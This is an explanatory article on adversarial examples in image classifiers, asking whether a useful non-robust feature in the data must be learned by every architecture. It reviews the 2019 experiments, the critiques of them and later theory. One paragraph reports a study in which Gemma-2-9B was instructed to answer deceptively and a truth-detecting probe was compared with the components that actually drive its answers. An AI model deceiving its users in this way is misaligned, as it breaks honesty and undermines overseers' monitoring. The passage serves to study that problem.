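# Why a learnable, well-generalising feature need not be picked up by every model architecture

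## What is the difference between a feature in the data and a feature a model learns?

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, for instance a photograph to "truck" or "frog". In modern machine learning, an engineer chooses an architecture instead of writing this function by hand. The architecture is the fixed design of a neural network, made up of layers of simple arithmetic units and the connections between them. Training then sets the weights, a large set of numbers that determine how strongly each unit responds to the units before it. A program starts with random weights, runs labelled examples through the network, scores the errors with a loss function, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times, in a process called gradient descent. The goal is generalisation, which means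 giving correct answers on new examples from the same distribution (the same source, with the same statistics) as the training examples.

A dataset usually contains many patterns that would help a network predict labels, but a given network may not use them all. Even if a pattern predicts the label on new data, one network trained on the dataset may use it while another does not. The question of which patterns a network uses came up in 2019 in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly changed on purpose to make a model misclassify them.

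The changes can be tiny. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers commonly let the attacker shift each pixel value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes. Researchers estimate it by running many strong attacks, so published figures are upper bounds. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 0% robust accuracy. Adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in training, helps a good deal but does not solve the problem. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust of 98 such CIFAR-10 models has 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% without it.

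### The 2019 definitions

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced at least part of the effect of such small changes to the data. Later work has largely kept their definitions, so the exact wording matters.

For a two-class problem, write the label y as +1 or −1. A feature is any function f from inputs to real numbers; one could, for instance, build a function that scores how furry the animal in a photograph looks. Ilyas and colleagues shift and rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that units of measurement make no difference. A feature is ρ-useful, for some number ρ above zero, if

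E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E stands for the average over the data distribution. In words, f tends to be positive when the label is +1 and negative when it is −1. A feature with the opposite tendency becomes useful on a change of sign.

Now let an adversary add to each input x a perturbation δ from some permitted set Δ(x). A useful feature is robust (formally, γ-robustly useful for some γ above zero) if

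E[ lowest value of y · f(x + δ) over all δ in Δ(x) ] ≥ γ

so that it still predicts the label after the worst permitted change. A useful feature that fails this test for every γ from zero upwards is non-robust.

These formulas depend only on a distribution and a set of permitted perturbations, not on a network, training set or algorithm. A feature can therefore be useful in this sense even if nobody trains a model that computes it.

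In a small example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two coordinates. The coordinate x₁ equals y with probability 0.9 and −y otherwise, while x₂ always equals 0.05y. An adversary may move each coordinate by up to 0.1. The feature x₁ already has mean 0 and variance 1, and its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The adversary can always lower y · x₁ by 0.1, which leaves a usefulness of 0.7, so x₁ is robust. Multiplying x₂ by 20 gives it unit variance. The rescaled feature equals y, so its usefulness is 1. But shifting x₂ by 0.1 shifts the rescaled feature by 2, which can change it from y to −y. Its usefulness under attack is therefore −1, so x₂ is not robust, even though it predicts the label better than x₁ when there is no attack.

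A classifier, in this framework, takes a weighted vote over a set F of features:

C(x) = sign( b + Σ w_f · f(x) ), with the sum running over the features f in F

Each feature has a weight w_f, and b is a constant. This matches the last step of a deep network, whose earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers (the activations of the next-to-last layer) and whose final layer computes their weighted sum. On this account, the features a network has learned are those activations. The simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider is minus the average of y times the weighted sum. If the length of the weight vector is fixed, this loss is lowest when each weight is proportional to the usefulness of its feature. In the example, the weights are in the ratio 0.8 to 1. The resulting classifier is right on every clean input, because x₂ determines the result whenever it disagrees with x₁, but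 wrong on every input under attack.

### What the framework takes for granted

Ilyas and colleagues assume that a classifier trained to minimise such a loss will use any useful feature in F, robust or not, because usefulness is the only property of a feature that affects the loss. For a fixed F and the simple loss above, this follows directly from the algebra. In a deep network, however, F is whatever the earlier layers compute once training has ended, perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand of all possible functions of an image. The algebra does not determine which features those will be. The paper's explanation of transfer, the success of an adversarial example made for one model against another, therefore also depends on the premise that any two models are likely to learn similar non-robust features.

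Three months later, in the online journal Distill, the same group listed two "non-claims", statements they had not intended to make (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019, *Discussion and Author Responses*). One was that adversarial examples are purely a result of the dataset. The presence of useful non-robust features in the data, they wrote, "doesn't mean that any model will learn to pick up these features". The features behind adversarial examples might, for example, be "only learnable by certain architectures". They presented no experiment to test this possibility. They still maintained that the data matter, because they had produced more robust networks by changing only the training set.

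### Four conditions between the data and the model

"Learnable" can mean several things. For a model to use a feature, the feature has to be useful on the data distribution. The architecture has to be able to express it, meaning that some setting of the weights computes it at least approximately. Training has to reach such a setting from a finite sample. And the trained model has to rely on the feature, meaning that its output would change if the feature changed.

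*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, traces the question of what an architecture can express to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. In 1969, they worked out which functions particular architectures could and could not represent.

In the two-coordinate example, suppose that the first layer of a network rounds each coordinate to the nearest whole number. Then x₁ becomes +1 or −1, even after an attack, since 0.9 and 1.1 both round to 1. But x₂ always becomes 0, because it stays between −0.15 and 0.15. Later layers cannot recover it, however much data or training the network gets. The best such network is right 90% of the time with or without an adversary, whereas the weighted vote over both features was right 100% of the time without one and 0% with one. Rounding therefore removes the vulnerability through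 x₂. The data have not changed, so by the 2019 definitions x₂ is still a useful non-robust feature with usefulness 1, even though this model does not use it.

An engineer can get the same behaviour without changing the architecture by training the ordinary network, which can express x₂, against the adversary. Each unit of positive weight on the rescaled x₂ then increases the loss by 1, and negative weight increases it even more, so the best weight is zero. The resulting classifier has 90% accuracy with or without the attack. On these inputs, the rounding network and the adversarially trained one have the same input-output behaviour, even though the architecture blocks the feature in the first and the training objective discourages it in the second. Any study that compares trained models and attributes the result to architecture therefore has to account for the training objective as well.

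Gradient descent can also leave a feature unused without an adversary. If the ordinary network receives the raw coordinates, starts with both weights at zero, and is trained with the simple loss from above, each step raises the weight on x₁ in proportion to 0.8 and the weight on x₂ in proportion to only 0.05, because the raw x₂ is so small. The second weight therefore stays at one sixteenth of the first, however long training runs. The contribution of x₂ to the vote is then about 320 times smaller than that of x₁, so the classifier always follows x₁ and is 90% accurate, even though other values of the same two weights would give 100%. Multiplying x₂ by 20 before training fixes this. The logistic loss, which is more common in practice, would also eventually lead the classifier to use x₂, because it gives most weight to examples the classifier still gets wrong.

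Whether a model learns a feature also depends on the sample size. On n examples, a useless feature will show a chance correlation with the label of roughly 1/√n, so a feature whose true correlation is 0.01 begins to stand out from the noise only at around ten thousand examples. With fewer, a learner of any architecture has little evidence that the feature is useful.

Reliance is the condition that researchers most easily take for granted, because they can find a quantity inside a network and conclude too quickly that the network uses it. They usually look for the quantity with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activations to predict some property of the input. The appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a simple counterexample, a network that takes three whole numbers i, j and k. Three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k and k, and their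 output weights are 0, 1 and 0 respectively. A probe can recover i + j from the first unit without error, but that unit has no effect on the output because its weight is 0.

*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes image networks trained to classify by one feature while other, irrelevant features varied. After training, probes could still decode the irrelevant features better than chance, but less well than from an untrained network. A successful probe therefore doesn't by itself show that a network has learned a feature, since random weights already preserve much of the information in the input.

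A more direct test of whether a model uses a feature is to remove it and see whether the output changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality* with Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split its activations into thousands of components and ranked these by how heavily a truth-detecting probe weighted them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top entries. Removing components that ranked high on both flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers. Removing the same number that only the probe weighted heavily flipped about 6%, and removing random components flipped 1%. The study covers one model and one task, but it found a wide gap between what a probe can read and what drives the answer.

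The literature does not use the word "feature" consistently. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) define a feature as one unit of a classifier's next-to-last layer. They call its counterpart in the data a "pattern", which they define as a set of inputs. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) define a useful feature as one that a network has learned and that correlates with the label, which combines the data and the model in a single definition. This causes no problems in a study of one architecture, but it makes the 2019 question impossible to ask, because a useful feature that a network has failed to learn becomes a contradiction in terms.

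Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, by contrast, separate "data features", which correlate statistically with the distribution, from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. However, their method for telling them apart still depends on the model. They check whether an adversarial example also changes the output of four more networks with the same architecture and training recipe but different random starting weights. This identifies the features that one architecture learns reliably, so it would miss a useful feature that only some other architecture can learn. They acknowledge that the method assumes separately trained networks converge to similar solutions, which is probably untrue for some architectures and datasets.

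### Is the definition too permissive?

Two comments in the Distill discussion criticised the definition of a non-robust feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition "vacuous". Under it, every distribution has non-robust features, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data.

Such a twin is easy to build in the two-coordinate example. Let g equal x₁ when x₁ is exactly +1 or −1, and let g have the opposite sign to x₁ everywhere else. The distribution only produces inputs with x₁ at exactly +1 or −1, so g and x₁ agree on all real data and have the same usefulness, 0.8. An adversary who nudges x₁ from 1 to 0.99 turns g from +1 to −1, and the usefulness of g under attack is −1. The fragility of g comes entirely from its values where there are no data, and anyone can define those values as they please.

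Dismissing g because no sensible classifier would compute it relies on a family of classifiers. Nakkiran's complaint is that the definition depends heavily on which functions one is prepared to consider, and so cannot describe the distribution alone. It is also not obvious how to restrict the family. Requiring continuity is not enough, because a continuous function can fall from 1 to −1 between x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 0.99, and a large enough ordinary network can express a fall that steep. To exclude g, one has to say something about which functions training tends to reach. Nakkiran wanted an intrinsic definition, one that depends only on the geometry of the distribution, and knew of no satisfactory one. Engstrom and colleagues responded to his experiments but did not address this objection. It does not affect their own experiments, which concern features that real networks had learned. But it does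 mean that the statement "the data contain non-robust features" is, by itself, true of any data and so gives a reader very little information.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, found a different weakness by working with linear features, which are weighted sums of the input coordinates. For these the usefulness under attack splits into two parts:

usefulness under attack = usefulness − ε · (‖a‖* / ‖a‖_Σ)

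Here a is the list of coefficients and ε is the size of the permitted perturbation. The numerator is how far a perturbation of size 1 can shift the weighted sum, and the denominator is the spread of that sum over the data. So the subtracted term is how far the adversary can shift the sum, relative to its spread. In the running example this term is 0.1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, which gives 0.7 and −1, as before.

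Goh then mixed a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one. We can illustrate this by adding a coordinate x₃, a coin flip of size 0.01 that is unrelated to the label. Rescaled by 100, it has usefulness 0, and the adversary can shift it by 10. The mixture (x₁ + 100x₃)/√2 has unit variance. Its usefulness is 0.8/√2, or about 0.57, and under attack this drops to (0.8 − 10.1)/√2, or about −6.6. The 2019 definitions therefore class the mixture as a useful non-robust feature, even though its predictive power comes entirely from the robust x₁ and its fragility comes from the noise in x₃.

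Ilyas and colleagues conceded that their framework allows mixtures like Goh's, but argued that their experiments rule them out. They had trained new classifiers on adversarially altered images labelled with the attacker's target class. If the original network had relied on such mixtures, the attack would have flipped only the useless part. The robust part would then have been paired with the wrong label, and the new classifiers would have failed on normal test images. Instead, they succeeded. This is a fair answer for the networks they tested, but it leaves the definition as loose as before, and both sides called a sharper one an open problem. Springer and colleagues later argued for an intermediate case, where a non-robust feature responds to a small but predictive piece of a larger, meaningful pattern, such as the whiskers of a cat. They found evidence that ordinary image networks learn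 such features.

### Information relative to a class of models

If usefulness has to be relative to a class of models, its definition can include that class. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) does this with a quantity called predictive V-information. Its motivating example is an encrypted message. By Claude Shannon's mutual information, the classical measure, the ciphertext carries a great deal of information about the sender's plans because unlimited computation would reveal them, but it carries practically none for a reader who cannot break the code.

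The definition starts from a predictive family V, a set of functions that each take an input x, or a blank ∅, and return probabilities for the possible labels. The family has to leave its user free to ignore the input, a technical condition that keeps the final quantity from going negative. Then:

Hᵥ(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) over all f in V

Hᵥ(Y) = lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](y) over all f in V

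Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X)

The term −log₂ f[x](y) is the surprise of the true label, in bits, under a predictor that gives it probability f[x](y). V-information is therefore how much access to the input reduces this surprise for the best predictor in the family V. If V contains every function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian spread, it is proportional to the R² of linear regression.

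In the two-coordinate example, the label contains 1 bit of information. For the family of all functions, the input carries the whole bit, because x₂ determines the label. For the family of networks that round their inputs, x₂ carries 0 bits and x₁ carries about 0.53, because x₁ agrees with the label nine times in ten. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) sets out a pointwise version of the measure, which scores single examples. The rounding network gains about 0.85 bits on each input where x₁ agrees with the label and loses about 2.3 bits on each input where it does not, which means it would have done better on those inputs by ignoring them.

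In Shannon's theory, the data processing inequality guarantees that no computation on an input can increase its mutual information with the label, but processing can increase V-information. Multiplying x₂ by 20 before it reaches the rounding layer raises the V-information of the input from 0.53 bits to 1, because the rescaled coordinate survives rounding. (The vulnerability also rises if the adversary can still alter the original input by 0.1.) As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, processing only makes information that was already there more usable for a given family. The early layers of a deep network do this for the final layer, and architectures differ in which of these processing steps they can easily perform.

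V-information gives an exact meaning to "useful to this class of models". Xu and colleagues prove that one can estimate it from samples, with an error that typically shrinks as 1/√n when the family is not too complex. But it does not measure robustness, because it averages over unaltered inputs. Nakkiran's g, for example, carries exactly as much V-information as x₁ in any family that can compute both. V-information also uses the best predictor in V, so it measures what an architecture could extract under ideal training. In practice, researchers usually estimate it by training a network from the family with gradient descent and recording its loss. A low estimate can then mean either that no function in the family can use the feature or that training did not find one that can.

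## What did the 2019 experiments on adversarial examples show?

The 2019 explanation of adversarial examples holds only if ordinary networks learn useful non-robust features and rely on them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by altering every image in a training set, training a new network on the altered images in the ordinary way, and measuring its accuracy on unaltered test images. If the new network does well, it must have learned something from the altered images that also holds for unaltered ones.

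The researchers used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of the large ImageNet collection grouped into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. They used a ResNet-50, a fifty-layer image classifier, to guide the perturbations. They measured each perturbation by its Euclidean length (the L2 norm), with pixel values running from 0 to 1, and usually allowed a length of up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of that length changes each number by a little over 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

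### Rebuilding images from one network's features

To build the "robust" set, Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 adversarially. For each training image x with label y, they recorded the network's learned features, the activations of its next-to-last layer. They picked another training image at random, regardless of y, and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent for 1,000 steps to bring its activations as close as possible to those of x. They added the adjusted image to the set with the label y.

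The features that the robust network uses then have nearly the same values as in x, so they remain useful. All other features should keep roughly the values they had in the random starting image, which is unrelated to y, so they should become useless. That these other features keep their values is an assumption, because gradient descent could also shift them while it adjusts the pixels.

The "non-robust" set came from the same procedure, but with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. Its name is a little misleading, because an ordinary network uses robust features too. The set contains whatever mixture of robust and non-robust features that network had learned.

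| CIFAR-10 training set and method | Accuracy on unaltered test images | Under attack of length 0.25 | Under attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| "Robust" set, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| "Non-robust" set, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

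The network in the third row was trained without adversarial examples, yet it classified nearly half of the test images correctly under the weaker attack, compared with under 5% for an ordinary network. It was still much less accurate under attack than the adversarially trained network, partly because the altered images it was trained on differ from real ones. In one run, accuracy under the weaker attack was 77% on the altered training images, 62% on new images altered in the same way, and 48% on ordinary test images.

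Ilyas and colleagues report the same results when the new network has a different architecture from the one used to alter the images, so the images do not simply encode one network's weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) re-tested both sets to examine whether networks can learn good representations from non-robust features alone.

Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the robust set is a counterexample to any claim that a standard ingredient of training, such as the ResNet design, produces vulnerable networks on every dataset. They are right, but this does not show which features a given design picks up from the original CIFAR-10 images.

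### Images labelled by their perturbations

The relabelled sets test non-robust features more directly. To build them, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 and chose a target class t for each image. They perturbed the image with 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and stored the result under the label t. PGD is a standard attack that repeatedly nudges the pixels towards the target and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds a limit. To a person, such a set looks entirely mislabelled, with a clear picture of a frog labelled "horse", for example.

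They chose t in two ways. In random relabelling, t is equally likely to be any class, so the visible content of an image is almost useless for predicting its new label. In fixed relabelling, t is always the class that follows the original one in the list, so if "horse" follows "frog", every image labelled "horse" shows a frog. The visible content then predicts the new label perfectly, but a network that learns this rule will be wrong on ordinary test images.

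| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to judge because its classes are uneven. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in it, so a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58% if each of the 203 contributed equally. But neither kind of relabelling makes "dog" the most common training label, so a network would not learn that shortcut from label frequencies.

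The two-coordinate example shows how a network can learn correct answers from wrong labels. x₁ equals the true label y nine times in ten, x₂ always equals 0.05y, and an attacker can move each coordinate by 0.1. With two classes, fixed relabelling makes the new label t = −y. The attack pushes x₂ from −0.05t to 0.05t, so x₂ agrees with the new label on every example. It barely changes x₁, which still mostly agrees with the old label. Training a new classifier on these wrongly labelled examples with the simple loss gives x₁ and the rescaled x₂ weights in the ratio −0.7 to 1. On unaltered inputs, x₂ always outweighs x₁, so the classifier is right every time.

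On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues tested which of the two available rules the network had learned. They scored the network trained on the fixed set against the true labels and against labels shifted by one class, which it would predict if it had learned from the visible content. It matched the true labels on 43.7% of test images and the shifted labels on 16.2%. When they built the fixed set with an adversarially trained network instead, the new network matched the true labels on 5.8% and the shifted labels on 65.5%. A small perturbation rarely changes a robust network's prediction, so these perturbations contained little that predicted t, and the new network learned from the visible content.

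### Robust features in the random set

A perturbation can also carry a little of a robust feature. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked how much of the accuracy from the relabelled sets this could explain. He took the ten linear features of a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, since their robustness can be calculated. He then trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled sets using only those features. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was 23.5% with random relabelling and 6.81%, which is below chance, with fixed relabelling.

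The two-coordinate example has the same leak. Under random relabelling, x₁ starts out unrelated to t, but the attack adds 0.1t to it, which creates a weak correlation of 0.1. A learner that could use only x₁ would give it a small positive weight and score 90% on unaltered inputs. Under fixed relabelling, the correlation is −0.7, so the same learner would give x₁ a negative weight and score 10%.

Goh compared his 23.5% with a total of 88%, which is the figure for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so the leak accounts for a larger share of the result than in his comparison. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, since nonlinear robust features might leak more. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, and said the leak was one of their reasons for building the fixed set. Goh agreed that the fixed set gives more reliable evidence. Its 43.7% is therefore better evidence for useful non-robust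 features than the higher 63.3%.

### The five-architecture test

Ilyas and colleagues made the fixed relabelled set with a ResNet-50, so the results above concern features that this network had learned. To find out whether other designs learn them too, they trained VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50 networks on the same set. All five are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, but they connect their layers differently. VGG-16 is a plain stack of layers. Inception-v3 applies filters of several sizes side by side, the two ResNets add each block's input to its output, and DenseNet passes the output of each layer to many later ones.

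For each architecture, Ilyas and colleagues recorded the accuracy on ordinary test images after training on the relabelled set, which measures how well the architecture can learn from the ResNet-50's perturbations. They also recorded the transfer rate, which is how often adversarial examples for the ResNet-50 also fool a network of that architecture trained normally on the original images. Architectures with higher accuracy also had higher transfer rates. The pattern held when, at Nakkiran's suggestion, they counted an attack as successful only if the second network gave the attacker's chosen class.

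The rounding network from the previous section, which cannot use x₂, shows why the two quantities should go together. When trained on the fixed relabelled data, it learns to answer the opposite of x₁ and scores 10% on unaltered inputs. Attacks made against the ordinary classifier do not change the rounding network's answers. The ordinary classifier scores 100% after the same training, and the attacks always succeed against it. On a plot of the two quantities, the rounding network would be at the bottom left and the ordinary classifier at the top right, because only the ordinary classifier can use x₂.

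The real architectures differed by degree. The simplest reading is that they share many but not all of the ResNet-50's non-robust features, or do not rely on them equally. This fits the idea that only certain architectures can learn some features, but the evidence is weak because it covers only five architectures. One is the same as the source network's, and none is a vision transformer, a later design that combines parts of an image quite differently.

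Low accuracy may also reflect slower learning overall. The fixed set is difficult because a network that relies on its visible content learns the wrong rule. An architecture that needs more steps or different settings may do badly on any difficult set. It might also have learned less of everything from the original images, including the features that make attacks transfer. The points would then line up even if all five architectures preferred the same features in the same order. Separating these explanations would require a comparison set of similar difficulty whose labels do not depend on the ResNet-50's features.

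The test also runs in only one direction, because every perturbation came from a ResNet-50 and so exploits features that a ResNet-50 uses. The experiment could not reveal any useful feature that VGG-16 might learn but ResNets miss.

### Perturbations that do not transfer

Not every adversarial example contains something another network can learn. Nakkiran showed this with a new attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. He trained ten more ResNet-18s from different random starting weights. At each step, his attack lowered the sum of two losses:

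loss of the target network on the attacker's class + average loss of the ten others on the true class

The first term pushes the image towards fooling the target network, and the second penalises any change that would also fool the other ten. Nakkiran then tested the finished examples on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had not been used in the attack.

When each pixel value could change by up to 8 out of 255 (an L-infinity limit), ordinary PGD fooled the target network 99.6% of the time and the new network 52.1% of the time. The new attack fooled the target 98.6% of the time but the new network only 0.8%. With an L2 limit of 2.5, five times the length used in 2019, the new attack reduced transfer from 82.5% to 1.7%.

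He next repeated the fixed relabelling experiment with both attacks. A new network trained on the L-infinity perturbations from ordinary PGD classified 23.7% of ordinary test images correctly. A network trained on those from the new attack classified 2.5% correctly and gave the shifted label on 75.9%. The second network had learned from the visible content because the perturbations contained nothing it could readily use.

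Even with ordinary PGD, Nakkiran's L-infinity network matched the shifted labels (40.4%) more often than the true ones (23.7%), whereas Ilyas and colleagues had found many more matches with the true labels. With his L2 attack, the network matched the true labels slightly more often (33.2% to 27.3%). He used ten attack steps instead of a hundred, different limits on perturbation size and a smaller source network, so the difference between the two studies has no single obvious cause. But such choices clearly affect how often a network matches each set of labels.

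In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the result. They had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing the "bugs" in a model will therefore not remove its vulnerability. They also added Nakkiran's dataset to the plot from the five-architecture test. The new point combined very low transfer with very low accuracy and fell close to the existing trend.

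Nakkiran's comparison networks were all ResNet-18s, so his attack finds weaknesses that one trained ResNet-18 has and other ResNet-18s lack. Since the networks share a design and training recipe, these weaknesses are quirks of a single training run, which can arise from the random starting weights. They are unlikely to be features that only a certain architecture can learn, because most networks with that architecture should learn such a feature. His second loss term would steer the attack away from one, because exploiting it would fool the other ten networks too.

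A variant of the method could look for such features by optimising perturbations to fool several ResNet-18s at once but not, say, ten VGG-16s. If the perturbations then transferred to new ResNet-18s but not to new VGG-16s, and new ResNet-18s could learn the true classes from them, the perturbations would be much closer to what the 2019 remark describes.

### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also built a dataset that, he argued, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and almost entirely black or white. The pixel values are −1 or +1 plus random noise of at most 0.1, and one label in ten is wrong. A linear classifier can separate black from white even if an attacker shifts every pixel by up to 0.9.

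Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 nearly black or nearly white images, some of them mislabelled, until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. Shifting each pixel by 0.01 was then enough to change how the network classified almost every test image. To match a wrong label, the network has to classify one nearly black image as white while classifying others that differ from it only by faint noise as black, so its output must change very steeply over tiny distances. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, before the network had fitted the wrong labels, it was robust.

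The data and the architecture are the same in both cases, and only the length of training differs. If two architectures were trained for the same number of steps, one might be robust and the other fragile simply because the fragile one had fitted the wrong labels sooner. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that the squares show overfitting can cause vulnerability. They also took this as support for their view that the data matter, since the same kind of network stays robust on this data if either the label noise or the overfitting is removed.

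### Learning from another network's mistakes

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) explained differently why the relabelled sets work. A trained network determined the perturbations paired with each label, so the labels carry information about that network. Training on them would then be an indirect form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another from its outputs.

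To show that perturbations are unnecessary, Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, to a test accuracy of 63.1%. He used it to label the 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A second ResNet-18, trained only on these unaltered images and their wrong labels, reached 49.7% on the test set. He also trained a small network on MNIST's handwritten digits and used it to label pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothes and these labels classified 91.04% of the real digits correctly.

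A third experiment used 32 random points in the plane with random labels. Wallace trained a small network to fit all 32, made adversarial examples for it, and trained a second network on those examples with the wrong labels. The second network gave the original label for 23 of the 32 original points, where guessing would give about 16. Since the labels were random, no pattern in them could hold for new points, so the second network had recovered part of what the first had memorised.

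Given this last result, we cannot conclude that a network's behaviour rests on useful features just because another network can recover it from perturbations. The second network also has to succeed on fresh data, as the CIFAR-10 networks did.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that distillation of features was the same as their own hypothesis. They argued that the new networks could not have been copying weights, because the results held across architectures. A student network can learn to classify new images from a teacher only if the teacher's features already generalise to new images. They added that labels matching a teacher's predictions are not enough for a network to learn the true classes. The labels in Nakkiran's dataset also match the source network's predictions, yet networks trained on it do not learn those classes.

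The two sides differ less than the titles suggest. Wallace is right that labels alone can pass on useful features, without perturbations, but this does not contradict the claim that ordinary perturbations contain useful features. His reading also offers a natural explanation of the five-architecture test, in which accuracy measures how much of a ResNet-50's behaviour each student model can learn from the ResNet-50's errors. His image experiments do not test how much this depends on the student's design, because he paired a ResNet-18 with another ResNet-18 and one simple convolutional network with another.

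### Why a network can learn from perturbations

The experiments left open how a faint, noise-like pattern can contain enough information to teach a class. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the first proof, for two classes and a network with one hidden layer. They built on an earlier theorem about training images that are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product ⟨x, x′⟩ of any two (the sum of the products of their matching pixel values) is close to zero. After long training on such images, the network classifies a new image z by the sign of

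s(z) = Σ λₖ yₖ ⟨xₖ, z⟩

where the sum runs over the training images xₖ with labels yₖ, and the λₖ are positive weights. In effect, the network adds up how much z resembles the images of one class and subtracts how much it resembles those of the other.

s changes fastest when the image moves along the weighted sum Σ λₖ yₖ xₖ. Let v be this sum, rescaled to length 1. An attack of length ε towards the label t then adds εtv to the image. The perturbation looks like noise, but it is a weighted sum of the entire training set, with one class added and the other subtracted.

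Now a second network trains on the perturbed images xₙ + εtₙv with the labels tₙ. If these are also nearly orthogonal, the same theorem applies, and the second network classifies z by the sign of

(weighted average of tₙ⟨xₙ, z⟩) + ε⟨v, z⟩

The labels drop out of the second term because tₙ · tₙ = 1, so every training example's contribution to it has the same sign as s(z), the first network's score. In the first term, the random labels give the contributions different signs, so they largely cancel. With enough images and pixels, the second term outweighs the first, and the two networks agree on most inputs. The exceptions are inputs that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

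Fixed relabelling is harder to explain in this way. With two classes, tₙ = −yₙ, and the first term no longer cancels. If all the weights are equal, the expression becomes (ε − ‖m‖)⟨v, z⟩, where m is the average of yₙxₙ and ‖m‖ is its length. The second network then agrees with the first only if the perturbation is longer than m. Kumano and colleagues' main theorem covers random labels. For flipped labels, they also assumed that ordinary classifiers focus on non-robust features. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves something close to this assumption in a simple case. On data with a particular built-in structure, ordinary training leads a two-layer convolutional network to learn mainly the non-robust feature, while adversarial training strengthens the robust one.

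Kumano and colleagues also repeated the relabelling experiments. With L2 perturbations on CIFAR-10 and a WideResNet (a ResNet with more units per layer), they obtained 77.1% accuracy for random relabelling and 42.8% for fixed relabelling, which is very close to the 2019 figure. They then added perturbations to pure random noise, which has no visible content that might help. Networks trained on the perturbed noise reached 27.9% on MNIST and 30.2% on Fashion-MNIST, well above the 10% expected from guessing, but only 10.2% on CIFAR-10. The theory predicts that learning from noise will work, so the failure on CIFAR-10 suggests that deep networks on natural images do something the one-layer model leaves out.

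The orthogonality condition is restrictive too. It forces the permitted perturbation to shrink as the training set grows, to sizes far below those of real attacks. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, removed it. Their second proof holds for any data distribution and any perturbation size but requires a very wide hidden layer, with a number of units that grows at least with the square of the number of input values. In such a network each weight barely moves during training, a situation known as lazy training, and this makes the mathematics tractable. The perturbation for an image xₙ then points, apart from a remainder, along

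Σ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) xₖ

for the simplest loss. Here Φ is a positive number that is larger when two images are more alike. The second network makes the same prediction as the first on any input where two simplified scores, one for each network, are both far enough from zero and have the same sign.

Both proofs assume that the two networks have the same architecture but different starting weights, so they explain why a network can learn from the perturbations of another like it, as in Nakkiran's and Wallace's experiments with ResNet-18s. In the second proof, Φ depends on the activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output) and on how the starting weights are drawn, and it affects both the perturbation and the second network's response to it. A network with a different architecture would weight the same images differently, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the two scores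 would still have the same sign. The proofs also cover only low-level features, since the perturbations are sums of raw training images, whereas the five networks in the 2019 test build up their features over many layers.

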